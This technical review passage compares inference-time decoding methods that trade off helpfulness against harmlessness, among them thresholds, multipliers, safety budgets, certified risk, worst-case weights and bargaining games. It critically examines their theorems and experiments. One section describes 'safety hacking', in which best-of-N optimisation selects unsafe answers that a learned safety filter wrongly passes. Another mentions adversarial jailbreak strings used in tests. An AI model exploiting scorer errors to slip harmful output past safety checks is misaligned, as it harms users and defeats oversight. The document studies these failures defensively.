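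### Whether thresholds are easy to choose

Chehade and colleagues say that finding a suitable threshold "is not particularly challenging in practice" once someone has a reward model, because GPT-4's judgements can show where acceptable scores begin. Their procedure is simple enough, but the threshold it produces applies only to one reward model and one judge. Every new reward model needs a new calibration, because a score of −12 on one model's scale means nothing on another's.

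The number may not mean the same thing for every prompt, because training on ranked pairs leaves the zero point of each prompt's scores undetermined. A score of −12 could be good for one question and poor for another. The Skywork scorer is also a general-purpose reward model, so a low score may reflect a bad answer more than a dangerous one.

Up to a tenth of the answers scoring above −12 were still harmful. If each part of the range held 20 answers, that estimate is based on 40, and with 36 of 40 harmless, the true harmless rate could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 97%. Taking equal numbers from each part also doesn't reflect how often a decoder produces each score. A decoder that stops raising the score once it reaches −12 will write many answers near −12, where more are likely to be harmful than near 0.

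Chittepu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini to rate answers for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the two ratings had a correlation of 0.73 across all their methods and settings. Scores from two reward models trained separately on the two criteria had a correlation of 0.13. A judge that largely reduces both criteria to overall quality is poorly suited to deciding what score on either one is acceptable.

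A threshold still has an advantage over a weight because a developer can explain "no more than this much harm" to a colleague or a regulator and check it on a sample, which is hard to do with a weight of 0.3. This advantage depends on someone having tied the scores to real outcomes.

### One multiplier for every prompt

Chittepu and colleagues avoid computing multipliers during decoding. Their method, LARA, calibrates a single multiplier beforehand and then gives any decoder the score

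helpfulness − μ × harm.

LARA describes μ as a shadow price for harmfulness, the economist's term for how much the best achievable result would improve if a limit were loosened slightly. To find μ, LARA draws several responses from the base model for each of a small set of prompts. It scores these responses and estimates the average harm at a trial value of μ. Average harm never rises as μ rises, so a binary search quickly finds the value at which average harm equals the developer's limit.

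For Llama-3.2-3B, the calibrated multiplier was 0.6. In best-of-N on test prompts from BeaverTails, a safety dataset, smaller multipliers exceeded the limit, while larger ones met it but reduced helpfulness more than necessary. This is better evidence of control than SITAlign's win-tie rates because it compares the outcome directly with the limit. LARA with best-of-N also had the best trade-off of the decoders tested, though Safe RLHF, which retrains the model under a similar limit, did better. GPT-4o-mini's ratings hardly changed with the multiplier. Chittepu and colleagues attribute this to the judge merging the criteria, but it means the case for LARA depends on scoring models.

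A theorem guarantees that the calibrated multiplier approaches the right one as the number of prompts and responses grows. The experiments are much more reassuring than this guarantee, because the error bound becomes small only with far more data than anyone would use. With rewards and costs between −1 and 1, a search range from 0 to 1 and β = 1, reducing the bound's sampling term alone to 0.1 takes about 240 million responses per prompt.

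### A budget for each response

Whereas SITAlign and LARA constrain averages, *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) limits the harm in each response. Its decoder, InferenceGuard, starts with a safety budget and subtracts harm scores as the text grows. If the budget is 10 and the first three blocks of text score 3, 4 and 2, one unit remains, so a fourth block scoring 2 would exceed the budget.

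The ideal version gives an infinite penalty to any response that exhausts its budget. If some policy has a finite average penalty, the best policy must stay within budget with probability one, because any chance of an infinite penalty makes the average infinite. This is what "almost surely safe" means in the title. The argument holds only if a safe response exists, costs are never negative and the decoder finds the exact optimum. Safety here means only what the cost model measures.

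In practice, InferenceGuard uses a large finite penalty and a small neural network called a critic. The critic takes the language model's internal state and the remaining budget as input, and predicts whether the budget will last and how helpful the finished response will be. Ji and colleagues trained it on five base-model responses to each training prompt. During decoding, the base model generates several possible blocks. The decoder penalises any block for which the critic predicts that the budget will run out, and continues from the best of the others. If all the blocks fail, it samples again and rules out the tokens that appeared at the same positions in the failed attempts.

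With InferenceGuard and a budget of 10, all responses from Beaver-7B-v3, a model already trained for safety, stayed within the limit, as did 91.04% of those from Alpaca-7B, which has no such training. The remaining 8.96% broke a limit that the ideal decoder would almost never break, even as measured by the cost model InferenceGuard used to steer.

Ji and colleagues also argue against multipliers. In their tests, decoders with a multiplier often had a reasonable average cost, but some responses exceeded the limit. These decoders also gave up helpfulness on answers that were already safe. A running budget avoids the second problem because it doesn't affect the choice until the decoder predicts that the budget will run out.

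### Certifying the chance of an unsafe response

In *C-SafeGen*, Kang, Chen and Li (2026) accept that some unsafe responses will get through and try to quantify reliably how many. Their decoder writes one claim, roughly a sentence, at a time. At each likely full stop or line break, a guardrail model (a classifier for unsafe text) rates the response so far. If the "safe" rating doesn't exceed the ratings for the unsafe categories by a set margin, the decoder deletes the last claim and writes another. When it gets stuck, it randomly changes the language model's stored internal values to produce more varied text.

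To obtain the certificate, the developer runs the decoder on a set of calibration prompts, averages the guardrail's estimates of risk and adds a margin for sampling error. If the average were 5% on 500 prompts, for example, the developer could state with 95% confidence that the decoder's average risk was at most about 7.5%. The developer can also test many settings at once and keep those that meet a chosen limit, after correcting for the number of tests.

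Kang and colleagues tested this on two sets of harmful requests, AdvBench and JailbreakBench, with strings of text added to defeat the model's safety training. All the settings certified for a risk of 10% stayed below that level. The decoder had the lowest risk of the six methods compared. It took about 7 seconds per response, or less than 5 with stored computations, while best-of-N with ten responses took more than 40.

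The certificate requires no assumptions about how the decoder works, which makes it stronger than the theorems behind SITAlign and InferenceGuard. It does require future prompts to resemble the calibration prompts, and an attacker will try to break that assumption. It also covers only risk as measured by the guardrail, so it excludes any harm the guardrail misses. These experiments measured risk and running time but not helpfulness, which matters because a decoder can easily be safe if it gives useless answers.

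Another theorem in *C-SafeGen* is doubtful. According to it, the decoder without the random changes reproduces the base model's distribution restricted to responses the guardrail accepts. Suppose a response is equally likely to open with claim 1 or claim 2, both acceptable, but only 10% of continuations are acceptable after claim 1, compared with 90% after claim 2. Responses in the restricted distribution then open with claim 1 only 10% of the time. The decoder, however, opens with claim 1 half the time, because it keeps the opening and rewrites only the claim that fails. This error does not affect the certificate, which depends only on measured results.

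*Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar limit to each prompt separately, counting made-up facts as violations. The probability of a violation among accepted outputs must stay below a set budget. The system samples outputs until it can certify that the prompt meets this requirement, then returns the next output. If it can't certify the prompt, it gives no answer, which the paper treats as a correct outcome. For a user who prefers no answer to a false one, this is closer to a real minimum than any multiplier.

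*Anchored Decoding* (2026) sets a limit that needs no reward model. To reduce the risk of reproducing copyrighted text, it imitates a useful but risky model while staying within a fixed KL divergence of a safe one, so the protection depends on how safe that second model is. The decoder divides the allowed divergence among the tokens. Because KL divergences add up along a text, the whole response stays within the limit if every step stays within its share. The decoder can compute the divergence exactly from the two models' probabilities, whereas a limit on harmlessness requires a forecast at every step.

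### Unsafe answers that pass the threshold

When a threshold applies to a learned score, maximising the main criterion can favour responses that the scorer wrongly passes. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies a best-of-N decoder that discards responses below a safety threshold and returns the remaining response with the highest reward. If one response in a hundred is unsafe but passes the filter and has a higher reward than any safe response could get, the decoder returns such a response about 63% of the time with 100 draws and about 99% of the time with 500.

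Wachi and colleagues prove that the probability of choosing an unsafe response can approach one even when the filter and the reward model both have tiny average errors. The outcome depends on whether safe or unsafe responses have more of the very highest rewards among those that pass the filter. Maximising helpfulness may well be dangerous here, since the most detailed answer to a harmful question can also be the most harmful.

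In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote 256 responses to each of 714 harmful prompts. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, filtered the responses at a strict threshold of 0.95, and a reward model called Beaver ranked those that passed. A third model, the HarmBench classifier, then classified the selected responses as safe or unsafe. As the number of candidate responses per prompt rose from 1 to 256, the share of selected responses that were unsafe rose from 9.1% to 13.4%. With a Skywork reward model and the same responses and filter, it fell to 6.8%.

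The researchers separated two causes of unsafe outputs. At N = 256, the decoder had no safe response to choose from in 1.6% of cases, whichever reward model it used. Beaver ranked an unsafe response above every safe one in another 11.7%, and Skywork did so in 5.3%. The threshold's effect therefore depended on what the decoder maximised, so a developer can't calibrate the threshold on safety scores alone.

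One remedy is to stop the decoder from favouring the highest-scoring responses too strongly. Wachi and colleagues prove that this limits the damage however large N becomes, but it can't remove unsafe responses that have already passed the filter. With Skywork, whose top choices were comparatively safe, the remedy raised the share of unsafe choices from 6.8% to 8.7%. Their proofs cover complete, independently drawn responses. They suspect that decoders that steer step by step towards high scores, as SITAlign does, may amplify the filter's mistakes even more, but they haven't tested this.

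## Choosing the weights by worst case or by bargaining

To set weights or thresholds, someone has to know in advance how much each criterion should count. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) argue in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models* that users and developers often don't know this. A developer can search for good weights on a set of sample prompts or infer them from facts about the user, but either guess can fail on a new prompt. Their decoder, RMOD, instead computes its own weights at every step and puts them on whichever criterion is doing worst.

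### A game between the decoder and the weights

RMOD treats each decoding step as a game. The decoder chooses probabilities π for the next block of text to make the following quantity as large as possible, and an imaginary opponent chooses the weights to make it as small as possible:

λ × [w₁ × V₁(π) + w₂ × V₂(π) + …] − KL(π, base).

V₁(π) is the average final reward on the first criterion if the next block comes from π and the base model writes the rest. The opponent's best move is to put all the weight on the criterion with the lowest value, so the decoder maximises that lowest value minus the usual penalty.

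Solving the game in this order is impractical because π has to cover every possible block. The problem is much easier if the opponent moves first, because the weights are then fixed when the decoder chooses. The decoder's best reply is the exponential rule for a weighted sum.

Swapping the order could change the result, since the player who moves second has more information. In the car example, the full answer A scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, the refusal B scores 0 and 1, and the guarded answer C scores 0.45 on both. Without the penalty, a decoder that must commit to one response can guarantee at most 0.45 if it moves first, by choosing C. If it moves second, it can always get at least 0.5, by choosing A when helpfulness has at least half the weight and B otherwise.

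The difference disappears if the decoder can randomise. Giving A half the time and B half the time guarantees 0.5 even if the opponent moves second. By the minimax theorem, the order of moves doesn't matter in RMOD's game either, because the objective is linear in the weights and concave in π, and any mixture of permitted choices is also permitted.

After the swap, Son and colleagues substitute the exponential rule into the objective. Everything cancels except the logarithm of its normaliser, so the opponent's problem is to find the weights that minimise

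log of the base model's average of exp(λ × [w₁ × V₁(z) + w₂ × V₂(z) + …]),

where z is a possible next block. This function is convex, so a search that keeps moving downhill can't get stuck in a false minimum. It also has only as many unknowns as there are criteria. At the solution, all criteria with a non-zero weight have the same average value under the steered model, and any criterion with no weight is doing at least as well.

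The game protects averages but may not protect each answer. With whole responses as blocks and λ = 5, the solution for the car example has equal weights and returns A 36% of the time, B 36% and C 28%. C, the guarded answer, is the least likely even though it is the only one that scores above zero on both criteria.

### The block-by-block algorithm

The practical version of RMOD builds on the blockwise form of Controlled Decoding. In the main experiments it repeats these steps:

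1. The base model writes 16 candidate blocks of 16 tokens each.
2. A value function estimates the final reward on every criterion for each candidate.
3. Starting from equal weights, a short search shifts weight towards the criteria with lower values.
4. The decoder keeps the candidate with the highest weighted value and continues from there.

The value function is a copy of GPT-2 Large with one output per criterion. It learns from the base model's responses, as in Yang and Klein's method.

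This algorithm differs from the game in two ways. When it searches for weights, it multiplies each candidate's contribution by its base probability. The candidates were already drawn from the base model, so this favors likely blocks twice. The algorithm also ends by picking one block, whereas the game's solution is a set of probabilities. In the car example with equal weights, A and B tie at 0.5 and C scores 0.45, so the algorithm returns A or B, each of which scores zero on one criterion.

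Son and colleagues use λ to adjust the weights, which stay nearly equal when λ is low and fall mostly on the worst criterion when it is high. In their tests on HH-RLHF, with λ from 0.1 to 10, the decoder concentrated on harmlessness at high λ and behaved much like a decoder with equal weights at low λ.

The exact solution can do the opposite. Suppose two blocks are equally likely, one with values of 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.2 for harmlessness, the other with 0.5 and 0.6. Under the base model, harmlessness averages 0.4, which is worse than helpfulness at 0.7. At λ = 2, the penalty keeps the decoder too close to the base model to close that gap, so harmlessness gets all the weight. At λ = 10, the decoder can bring both averages to 0.55, and helpfulness gets 26% of the weight. As λ grows further, the two weights approach 50% each.

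The effect of λ in the experiments probably comes from the search. The search starts from equal weights, and each update is proportional to λ, so with a small λ the weights stay nearly equal. A developer can still use λ to move between the two behaviours, but a more thorough search might remove or reverse the effect.

### How RMOD performed

All the experiments used Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, as the base model. Son and colleagues used 1,024 prompts from HH-RLHF and had GPT-4o score each answer separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. They measured the worst-case win rate, which is the share of prompts on which the lower of an answer's two scores beats the lower score of the base model's answer. The table includes best-of-16 decoders that choose among complete responses using the reward models directly.

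| Decoder | Worst-case win rate |
|---|---|
| RMOD | 59.1% |
| Best-of-16, helpfulness only | 58.5% |
| Controlled Decoding, equal weights | 57.6% |
| Best-of-16, equal weights | 57.0% |
| Best-of-16, highest worst-case reward | 52.6% |
| Best-of-16, harmlessness only | 51.1% |

RMOD came first, but it beat equal weights by 1.5 percentage points, and with this many prompts each figure has a standard error of about 1.5 points. Selecting for helpfulness alone did almost as well. The decoder that applied the worst-case rule most literally, by keeping the response with the highest minimum score, came second to last. Son and colleagues blame over-optimisation of the harmlessness reward model, since both decoders that relied heavily on it got worse when they had more responses to choose from.

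The advantage is clearer when the reward models score the responses. RMOD's worst-case reward was 1.27, compared with 1.12 for equal weights, at nearly the same limit on drift from the base model. With 8 candidates per block, RMOD scored 1.13, so in this test the worst-case rule raised the worst-case reward about as much as doubling the number of candidates did.

In one example, a user asked the model which part of its body it found ugliest. Equal weights produced an explanation that a language model has no body, along with remarks about kindness and creativity. This answer scored 1.88 for harmlessness and −0.35 for helpfulness. RMOD's answer added reasons why beauty standards are subjective and suggestions for where to find support. Harmlessness fell to 1.41, while helpfulness rose to 1.15.

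Son and colleagues also ran MOD and rewarded soups, the two methods that combine tuned models, at six weightings from all harmlessness to all helpfulness. Both had a lower worst-case reward than Controlled Decoding with equal weights. This is weak evidence against mixing models, for two reasons. First, the blockwise decoders chose among 16 candidates at every step, while MOD and rewarded soups wrote a single response. Second, the tuned models came from a reinforcement-learning method that can move a model very far from the base model, and heavily tuned models retain little usable information about compromises. A model trained the same way on both rewards had a KL divergence of 336 from the base model, against at most 28 for the blockwise decoders.

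Finding the weights adds little time. RMOD took 3.28 seconds per 100 tokens, under 4.5% longer than the 3.14 seconds for ordinary Controlled Decoding. Drawing and scoring the candidates takes most of the time, since a single response took 0.32 seconds. Son and colleagues also trained a model to imitate RMOD's answers, which avoids this step.

The researchers tried blocks of 16, 64 and 256 tokens on HH-RLHF, and smaller blocks gave higher win rates. Mudgal and colleagues had found longer blocks better, but they compared decoders at equal divergence from the base model. Smaller blocks let the decoder select more often and drift further from that model.

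### More criteria

One test used UltraFeedback, a collection of varied instructions, with five criteria: safety, instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Weighting the criteria equally sacrificed safety for gains in the other four. RMOD raised the worst-case reward more than equal weights did at four of the five block sizes tested. RMOD's weights also changed within a single answer. In one answer, it put most of the weight on truthfulness for the first two blocks, then shifted some to safety, whose predicted value had stayed low.

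When Son and colleagues removed safety, the remaining four criteria tended to rise and fall together. RMOD then had a higher average score than equal weights on every criterion. This is odd in theory, because equal weights are meant to maximize the total score, so a worst-case rule shouldn't beat them on all four. Errors in the value function may partly explain the result. If so, some of RMOD's advantage elsewhere may also come from something other than protecting the worst criterion.

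The largest test used ValuePrism, a dataset of everyday situations linked to values, rights and duties. The language model wrote a one-sentence comment on each situation, and a scoring model estimated how strongly the comment supported each of up to ten values, such as autonomy, compassion and the right to life. RMOD consistently beat equal weights, but the worst-case reward of both methods fell as the researchers added values.

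Some of this decline is automatic, because even with the same text, adding an eleventh score to a list of ten can lower the minimum but can't raise it. Hard-to-satisfy values also contribute. When the researchers added the ten values in reverse order, the worst-case reward started lower, which suggests that a few values near the end of the original list were especially hard to satisfy.

### When scores don't share a scale

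A worst-case rule compares a helpfulness score with a harmlessness score to find the worst criterion. The zero point of each score is arbitrary. This doesn't matter when the weights are fixed, but if every helpfulness score rose by 10, RMOD would stop giving helpfulness any weight. Son and colleagues standardised the rewards for UltraFeedback, but the worst criterion is then only the one furthest below the level of a typical answer from the base model, which may be quite safe and not very helpful.

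Multiplying the scores keeps their scales from affecting which option is best. Doubling every harmlessness score, for example, doubles the product for every option. Adding a constant to every harmlessness score can still change the best option, though, and the scores can't be negative. *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes Nash welfare, the geometric mean of the scores, as a compromise between maximising the average and maximising the minimum.

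*Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* (Blair and Larson, 2025) applies both rules during decoding, with people in place of criteria. Each person's score for a statement is the probability a language model gives it when prompted with that person's written opinion on the issue. The scores all come from the same model and the same kind of prompt, so they are easier to compare than the outputs of unrelated reward models.

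The Nash rule produces a lottery over statements with a fairness guarantee known as the core. Each group controls a share of the probability equal to its share of the people, so a third of the people control a third of the probability. The lottery is in the core if no group could use its own share to make one member better off and none worse off. Treat the two criteria in the car example as two people. The Nash rule returns A half the time and B half the time, so each criterion gets 0.5. Neither could do better alone, because putting its own half of the probability on its favourite response would also give it 0.5. If the decoder always returned A, harmlessness would get 0 when it could get 0.5 alone, so that lottery would not be in the core.

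Finding this lottery requires a list of every possible statement. Blair and Larson checked the guarantee on a toy tree with three token choices at each of four steps, which makes 81 statements. For longer texts, they propose choosing among blocks of tokens, but the guarantee then covers only the statements that those blocks can form.

They use the worst-case rule to write a single statement. Their beam search extends several partial statements at once and keeps the four that score best for the least satisfied person. Averaged over three issues, that person's perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns the text a higher probability, was 2.87 with beam search and 6.35 with best-of-4.

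Unlike RMOD, this search compares scores of the same text, so it can't offset a statement that one person hates with another that someone else hates. The evidence that people would like the results is weak. The search optimised the same measure the researchers used to judge it, and plain, predictable wording also lowers perplexity. In a separate test with 42 people, the model's scores correlated only fairly weakly with the participants' own ratings.

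### Criteria that pay for influence

CAGE, the decoder from *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment* (May 2026), takes weights from the user but doesn't apply them directly. It uses an economic model, introduced in Bernheim and Whinston's *Common Agency* (1986), in which several parties independently try to influence the same agent. In CAGE, the agent is the language model, and each criterion is a party that offers incentives for particular tokens.

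At each step, the decoder considers the base model's 50 most likely tokens. For each token, a reward model for criterion j gives a score q_j, which the user's weight w_j converts into the token's value to party j. That party then offers an incentive y_j between zero and that value. The total incentive Y is the sum of these offers. The language model responds with the usual exponential rule, with Y as the reward and τ (tau), equivalent to 1/λ, as the penalty coefficient.

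Each party's payoff is

the average, over tokens drawn from the new probabilities, of w_j × q_j − y_j.

A larger offer makes a favoured token more likely, but the party pays the offer whenever the model picks that token. In equilibrium, no party can raise its payoff by changing only its own offers. CAGE looks for an equilibrium by repeatedly improving each party's offers in turn until they stop changing.

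In the car example, the three responses are the candidates, the weights are 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on harmlessness, and τ = 0.2. The full answer A is worth 0.70 to the helpfulness party, which offers only 0.14 for it. The harmlessness party offers nothing, because it would have to give up more than it gained from any increase in refusals. The model returns A 50% of the time and B and C 25% each. An ordinary weighted sum with the same τ returns A 70% of the time, C 20% and B 10%.

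The offers follow a simple pattern. Setting the derivative of a party's payoff to zero gives

y_j = w_j × q_j − (the party's payoff + τ), or zero if this is negative.

So a party pays only for tokens worth more than a cut-off, which is 0.56 for helpfulness in the example. Its payment never reaches the cap set by the user's weight, because paying a token's full worth would leave no profit. Subtracting the same number from every token's score wouldn't affect the probabilities, so bargaining changes the result only by treating all tokens below the cut-off as equally worthless.

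This is a questionable way to handle harmlessness. Safe decoding requires distinguishing a slightly risky token from a disastrous one, but both may fall below the cut-off. Because offers can't be negative, the harmlessness party can make a bad token less likely only by making offers for the alternatives.

### The theorems

According to the paper's main theorem, the equilibrium maximises an adjusted version of the user's weighted sum:

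average weighted reward − J × τ × KL(π, base) − J × c(π).

J is the number of criteria. The last term, c(π), is τ times the largest value of log(base probability / new probability) over the candidates, so it grows quickly if any token becomes far less likely than under the base model. If the theorem is right, CAGE is a weighted-sum decoder with a penalty J times as strong and a second penalty for suppressing tokens.

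The formula doesn't fit the car example. Its value is highest at the base probabilities of one third each, but the parties' payoffs lead to 50%, 25% and 25%. The proof uses a result from economics that requires each party to be able to cancel out its rivals' offers, which CAGE prevents by ruling out negative offers. The proof also drops a term as constant, although the term changes with π.

Another theorem states that the equilibrium probabilities and the total incentive are unique. Its proof maximises a similar formula that omits the factor J and has a single peak. In the example, that peak gives A about 35%, so it isn't the equilibrium either. There may well be only one equilibrium, but this proof doesn't establish that.

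The guarantee that small errors in the rewards cause only small changes in the output requires a large τ. For two criteria and 50 tokens, τ would have to be about two million times a bound on the parties' unpaid worth, but the experiments used τ = 0.1. The convergence theorem proves that if the repeated updates converge, they reach a point where no small change helps. It does not prove that they converge.

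### Why a criterion should pay

In the economic model, payments matter because someone receives them. *Common Agency and Coordination* applies the theory to lobbies that pay a government for favourable taxes and subsidies. A lobby gives up other uses of the money it pays, and in one case the paper analyses, the government captures all the gain.

In a decoder, by contrast, the incentive is just a number added to a token's score. No one receives it, and a reward model doesn't benefit from offering less. Neither does the user, who asked for a high weighted sum. Even in the original setting, Bernheim and Whinston found that independent parties bring about an action at the lowest total cost, but that the choice of action is efficient only under a strict condition.

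The paper favours bargaining because a single weighted score may hide conflicts between criteria. But the user's weights already determine how to settle such conflicts, and the parties' payoffs add no information about what the user wants. A better defence is that reward models are noisy, and a rule that ignores small differences among low-scoring tokens could filter out some of the noise. That would be a reason to use a cut-off even without a bargaining game to justify it.

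### Whether bargaining explains the results

The safety experiment used 7B reward models and 1,000 prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF-10K. CAGE reused the reward models trained for GenARM, so it needed no extra training. Each cell in the middle columns gives hypervolume, then mean inner product.

| Method | Alpaca-7B | Alpaca-65B | Seconds per prompt (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOD | 114, 0.513 | – | – |
| GenARM | 111, 0.506 | 262, 0.722 | 22 |
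| PARM | 103, 0.502 | 222, 0.657 | 14 |
| CAGE | 261, 0.795 | 356, 0.828 | 67 |

With the 7B model, CAGE's hypervolume was 129% higher than that of MOD, the next best method, and its mean inner product was 55% higher. The paper reports "more than 200%" and "more than 150%" because it gives CAGE's scores as percentages of MOD's. Applying the same game to PARM's single reward model raised its hypervolume from 103 to 177. CAGE takes three times as long as GenARM because it runs a numerical solver at every token.

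These gains are large, but the methods also differed in how strongly they steered the model. GenARM added the reward models' log-probabilities multiplied only by the weights, which sum to one. CAGE measured each token's score relative to the base model and divided the incentives by 0.1, which made them ten times as large. Bargaining weakens the steering for any given τ, but CAGE may still have steered more strongly than GenARM overall.

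The paper's tests suggest that steering strength matters a great deal. With 50 candidate tokens, raising τ from 0.2 to 0.3 and then 0.4 weakened the steering and lowered hypervolume from 271 to 240 and then 219, meaning a worse set of trade-offs. With 20 candidates and τ = 0.1, hypervolume was 329.

The evaluation of CAGE lacks a comparison with a plain weighted sum over the same reward models, with its strength tuned as freely as CAGE's. In the car example, such a sum comes close to the bargained result without solving a game. With λ = 2.2 instead of 5, it returns A 50% of the time, C 29% and B 21%. A weighted sum at full strength might do badly with real reward models. The softening would then be useful, but a developer could also soften the weighted sum by raising τ.

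CAGE was only slightly ahead of GenARM in the other experiment, which added humour as a third criterion and kept τ at 0.1. Across 31 weightings and 200 prompts, CAGE's hypervolume was 7.26 against GenARM's 7.17, and its mean inner product was 0.723 against 0.684. CAGE did much better than GenARM when the user cared only about helpfulness and humour, but worse on both measures when the user cared only about harmlessness and humour.

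## Whether thresholds and worst-case rules achieve what weights cannot

Weighted decoding, SITAlign's thresholds, RMOD's worst-case rule and CAGE's bargaining all change the base model's probabilities with the same formula:

new probability of a token or block ∝ base probability × exp(combined score).

They compute the combined score differently. In the table, V₁ and V₂ are the estimated final rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness, and y₁ and y₂ are the offers in CAGE's game.

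| Method | Combined score | What sets the balance | When it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted decoding | λ × (w₁V₁ + w₂V₂) | The user's weights | Never within a response |
| SITAlign | (V₁ + μV₂) / β | A multiplier computed from the user's threshold | At every token |
| RMOD | λ × (w₁V₁ + w₂V₂) | Weights computed to protect the worst criterion | At every block |
| CAGE | (y₁ + y₂) / τ | A game in which the user's weights cap the offers | At every token |

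At any single step, SITAlign's formula is a weighted sum. A multiplier of μ is equivalent to weights of 1/(1 + μ) and μ/(1 + μ) with λ = (1 + μ)/β. For the first token in the car example, where μ was 0.80 and β was 0.2, the weights are 0.56 and 0.44, and λ is 9. A user who knew these numbers could have entered them directly, and the same is true of the weights in RMOD's game. Anything these methods achieve that fixed weights can't must therefore come from changing the weights between steps or from applying the rule to something other than an average.

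### Two complaints about weighted sums

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *ParetoHqD* that weights fail when the Pareto front is concave, meaning that it sags inward between its ends. Only the endpoints of such a front can have the highest weighted sum. Their method fine-tunes models on small sets of high-scoring responses.

The car example has such a front. The full answer A scores 1 on helpfulness and 0 on harmlessness, the refusal B scores 0 and 1, and the guarded answer C scores 0.45 on both. If helpfulness has weight w and harmlessness has weight 1 − w, the weighted sums are w for A, 1 − w for B and 0.45 for C. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so C never scores highest, although no other response dominates it. Gu and colleagues add that a weighted sum can give very different responses the same score, as it does for A and B at equal weights.

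The other complaint is about compensation, where a high score on one criterion can hide a serious violation on another. Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) raise it in *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* and call for hard constraints or a lexicographic order, in which the most important criterion decides and the next one only breaks ties.

They are right that, as long as helpfulness has some weight, a large enough gain in it outweighs any given harm. When scores have an upper limit, a developer can prevent this by putting more weight on harmlessness, but in this example that makes the decoder refuse. The full answer (A) loses to the guarded one (C) only if the weight on helpfulness is below 0.45, and at any such weight the refusal (B) scores more than 0.55 and beats both.

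A strict lexicographic order with harmlessness first would choose B, which has the highest harmlessness score. Choosing C requires harmlessness to stop counting once it is good enough, as it does under a threshold. Bao and colleagues also tested four models on 91 invented prompts and found that only 13.7% of responses handled conflicts, disagreements or missing information properly. That test didn't compare ways of combining rewards, so it isn't evidence that weighted sums caused the failures.

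### Why averages have no concave part

The usual reply to the geometric complaint is that it doesn't apply to average rewards. Given any two decoders, a third can choose between them at random for each prompt, using the first with probability p and the second otherwise. On every criterion, its average reward is p times the first decoder's average plus (1 − p) times the second's. Every point on the straight line between two achievable averages is therefore achievable too, so the set of achievable averages is convex.

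If an average is Pareto-optimal, the set of achievable averages doesn't overlap with the set of points that are better than it on every criterion. Both sets are convex, so a straight line separates them (a plane, if there are three criteria). The slope of that line gives a weight for each criterion. None of the weights can be negative, because improving a criterion never takes a point out of the set of better points. With those weights, no achievable average has a higher weighted sum than the Pareto-optimal one.

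*Panacea* (Zhong, Ma and colleagues, 2024), a method that trains one model to follow any weights, includes a proof of this kind for language models. The proof accounts for the KL penalty but treats the penalty for a mixture as the average of the separate penalties, when the true penalty is usually smaller. In the car example, always giving A and always giving B each have a KL divergence of 1.10 from the base model, but giving each half the time has a divergence of 0.41. The error in the proof doesn't affect its conclusion, because the smaller penalty makes mixing even better than the proof requires.

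Other rules don't reach new averages either. *Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) studies step-by-step decision problems and covers any rule that counts an improvement on one criterion as an improvement overall. With K criteria, the best policy under such a rule is Pareto-optimal, and a mixture of at most K deterministic policies can achieve it. Since the achievable averages again form a convex set, that policy also maximizes a weighted sum of the criteria for some choice of weights.

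One condition of the argument is that the decoder can randomise. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies*, show by example that weights can miss Pareto-optimal policies when it can't. Greedy decoding doesn't randomise, because it always takes the highest-scoring token. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) therefore examines separately, for each class of policies, whether weighted sums and worst-case rules can find all the Pareto-optimal policies in that class.

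The decoder must also be able to produce every possible distribution over responses. Zhong and colleagues consider this easy to satisfy because language models are so flexible. But a method that just mixes two tuned models, for example, can produce only a small subset of these distributions, and the best points in that subset may well form a concave curve.

Even when all the conditions hold, the weights that make an outcome optimal may make other outcomes equally good, so the decoder may not return the intended one. Without a KL penalty, equal weights give A, B and every mixture of the two the same score of 0.5. The decoder always returns A at a weight of 0.51 on helpfulness and always returns B at 0.49. Qiu and colleagues criticize weighted sums for this poor control. A KL penalty removes the tie because it leaves only one best distribution for each set of weights.

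### What each rule does with the guarded answer

The table applies five rules to the car example, all without a KL penalty.

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Highest weighted sum | A if helpfulness has more than half the weight, B if it has less |
| Most helpful response with a harmlessness score of at least 0.4 | C |
| Response with the highest worst-case reward | C |
| Most helpful mixture with average harmlessness of at least 0.4 | A 60%, B 40% |
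| Mixture with the highest worst-case average | A 50%, B 50% |

A threshold of 0.4 on each response rules out A and leaves C as the choice, since C is more helpful than B. A worst-case rule also picks C, because A and B each score 0 on one criterion. If the threshold applies to the average instead, the decoder can meet it by refusing (B) 40% of the time and giving the full answer (A) the rest of the time, for an average helpfulness of 0.60. Combining A with C would require using C 89% of the time, and average helpfulness would be 0.51.

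So a threshold on averages still allows compensation, because refusals to some users can offset full answers to others. Anyone who sends the prompt three times has a 94% chance of getting the full answer at least once. An average is the right thing to limit for a quantity that adds up over many responses, such as computing time, but it gives poor protection when one harmful answer is enough to do the damage.

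Adding the KL penalty at λ = 5 changes the fourth row to A 47%, B 30% and C 23%. A weighted decoder produces the same distribution with λ = 9.5 and weights of about 0.52 and 0.48.

Qiu and colleagues recommend a rule called Tchebycheff scalarisation, which combines weights with a worst case. For each criterion, it multiplies the weight by the shortfall from the best attainable score, then makes the largest product as small as possible. For single responses in the example, the rule picks C whenever the weight on helpfulness is between about 0.36 and 0.64. Qiu and colleagues apply the rule to averages instead. In the example, with equal weights, it then returns A half the time and B the other half.

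*Panacea* contains both versions. Its general formula compares average scores, while its formula for reinforcement learning finds each response's largest weighted shortfall and then averages these shortfalls. The second version is an ordinary reward, so any decoder that takes a single reward can use it. With this reward, equal weights and λ = 5, the exponential formula would return C 61% of the time. Zhong and colleagues found the rule less suitable for reinforcement learning because the best attainable reward is hard to determine, and their reported reinforcement-learning results use weighted sums.

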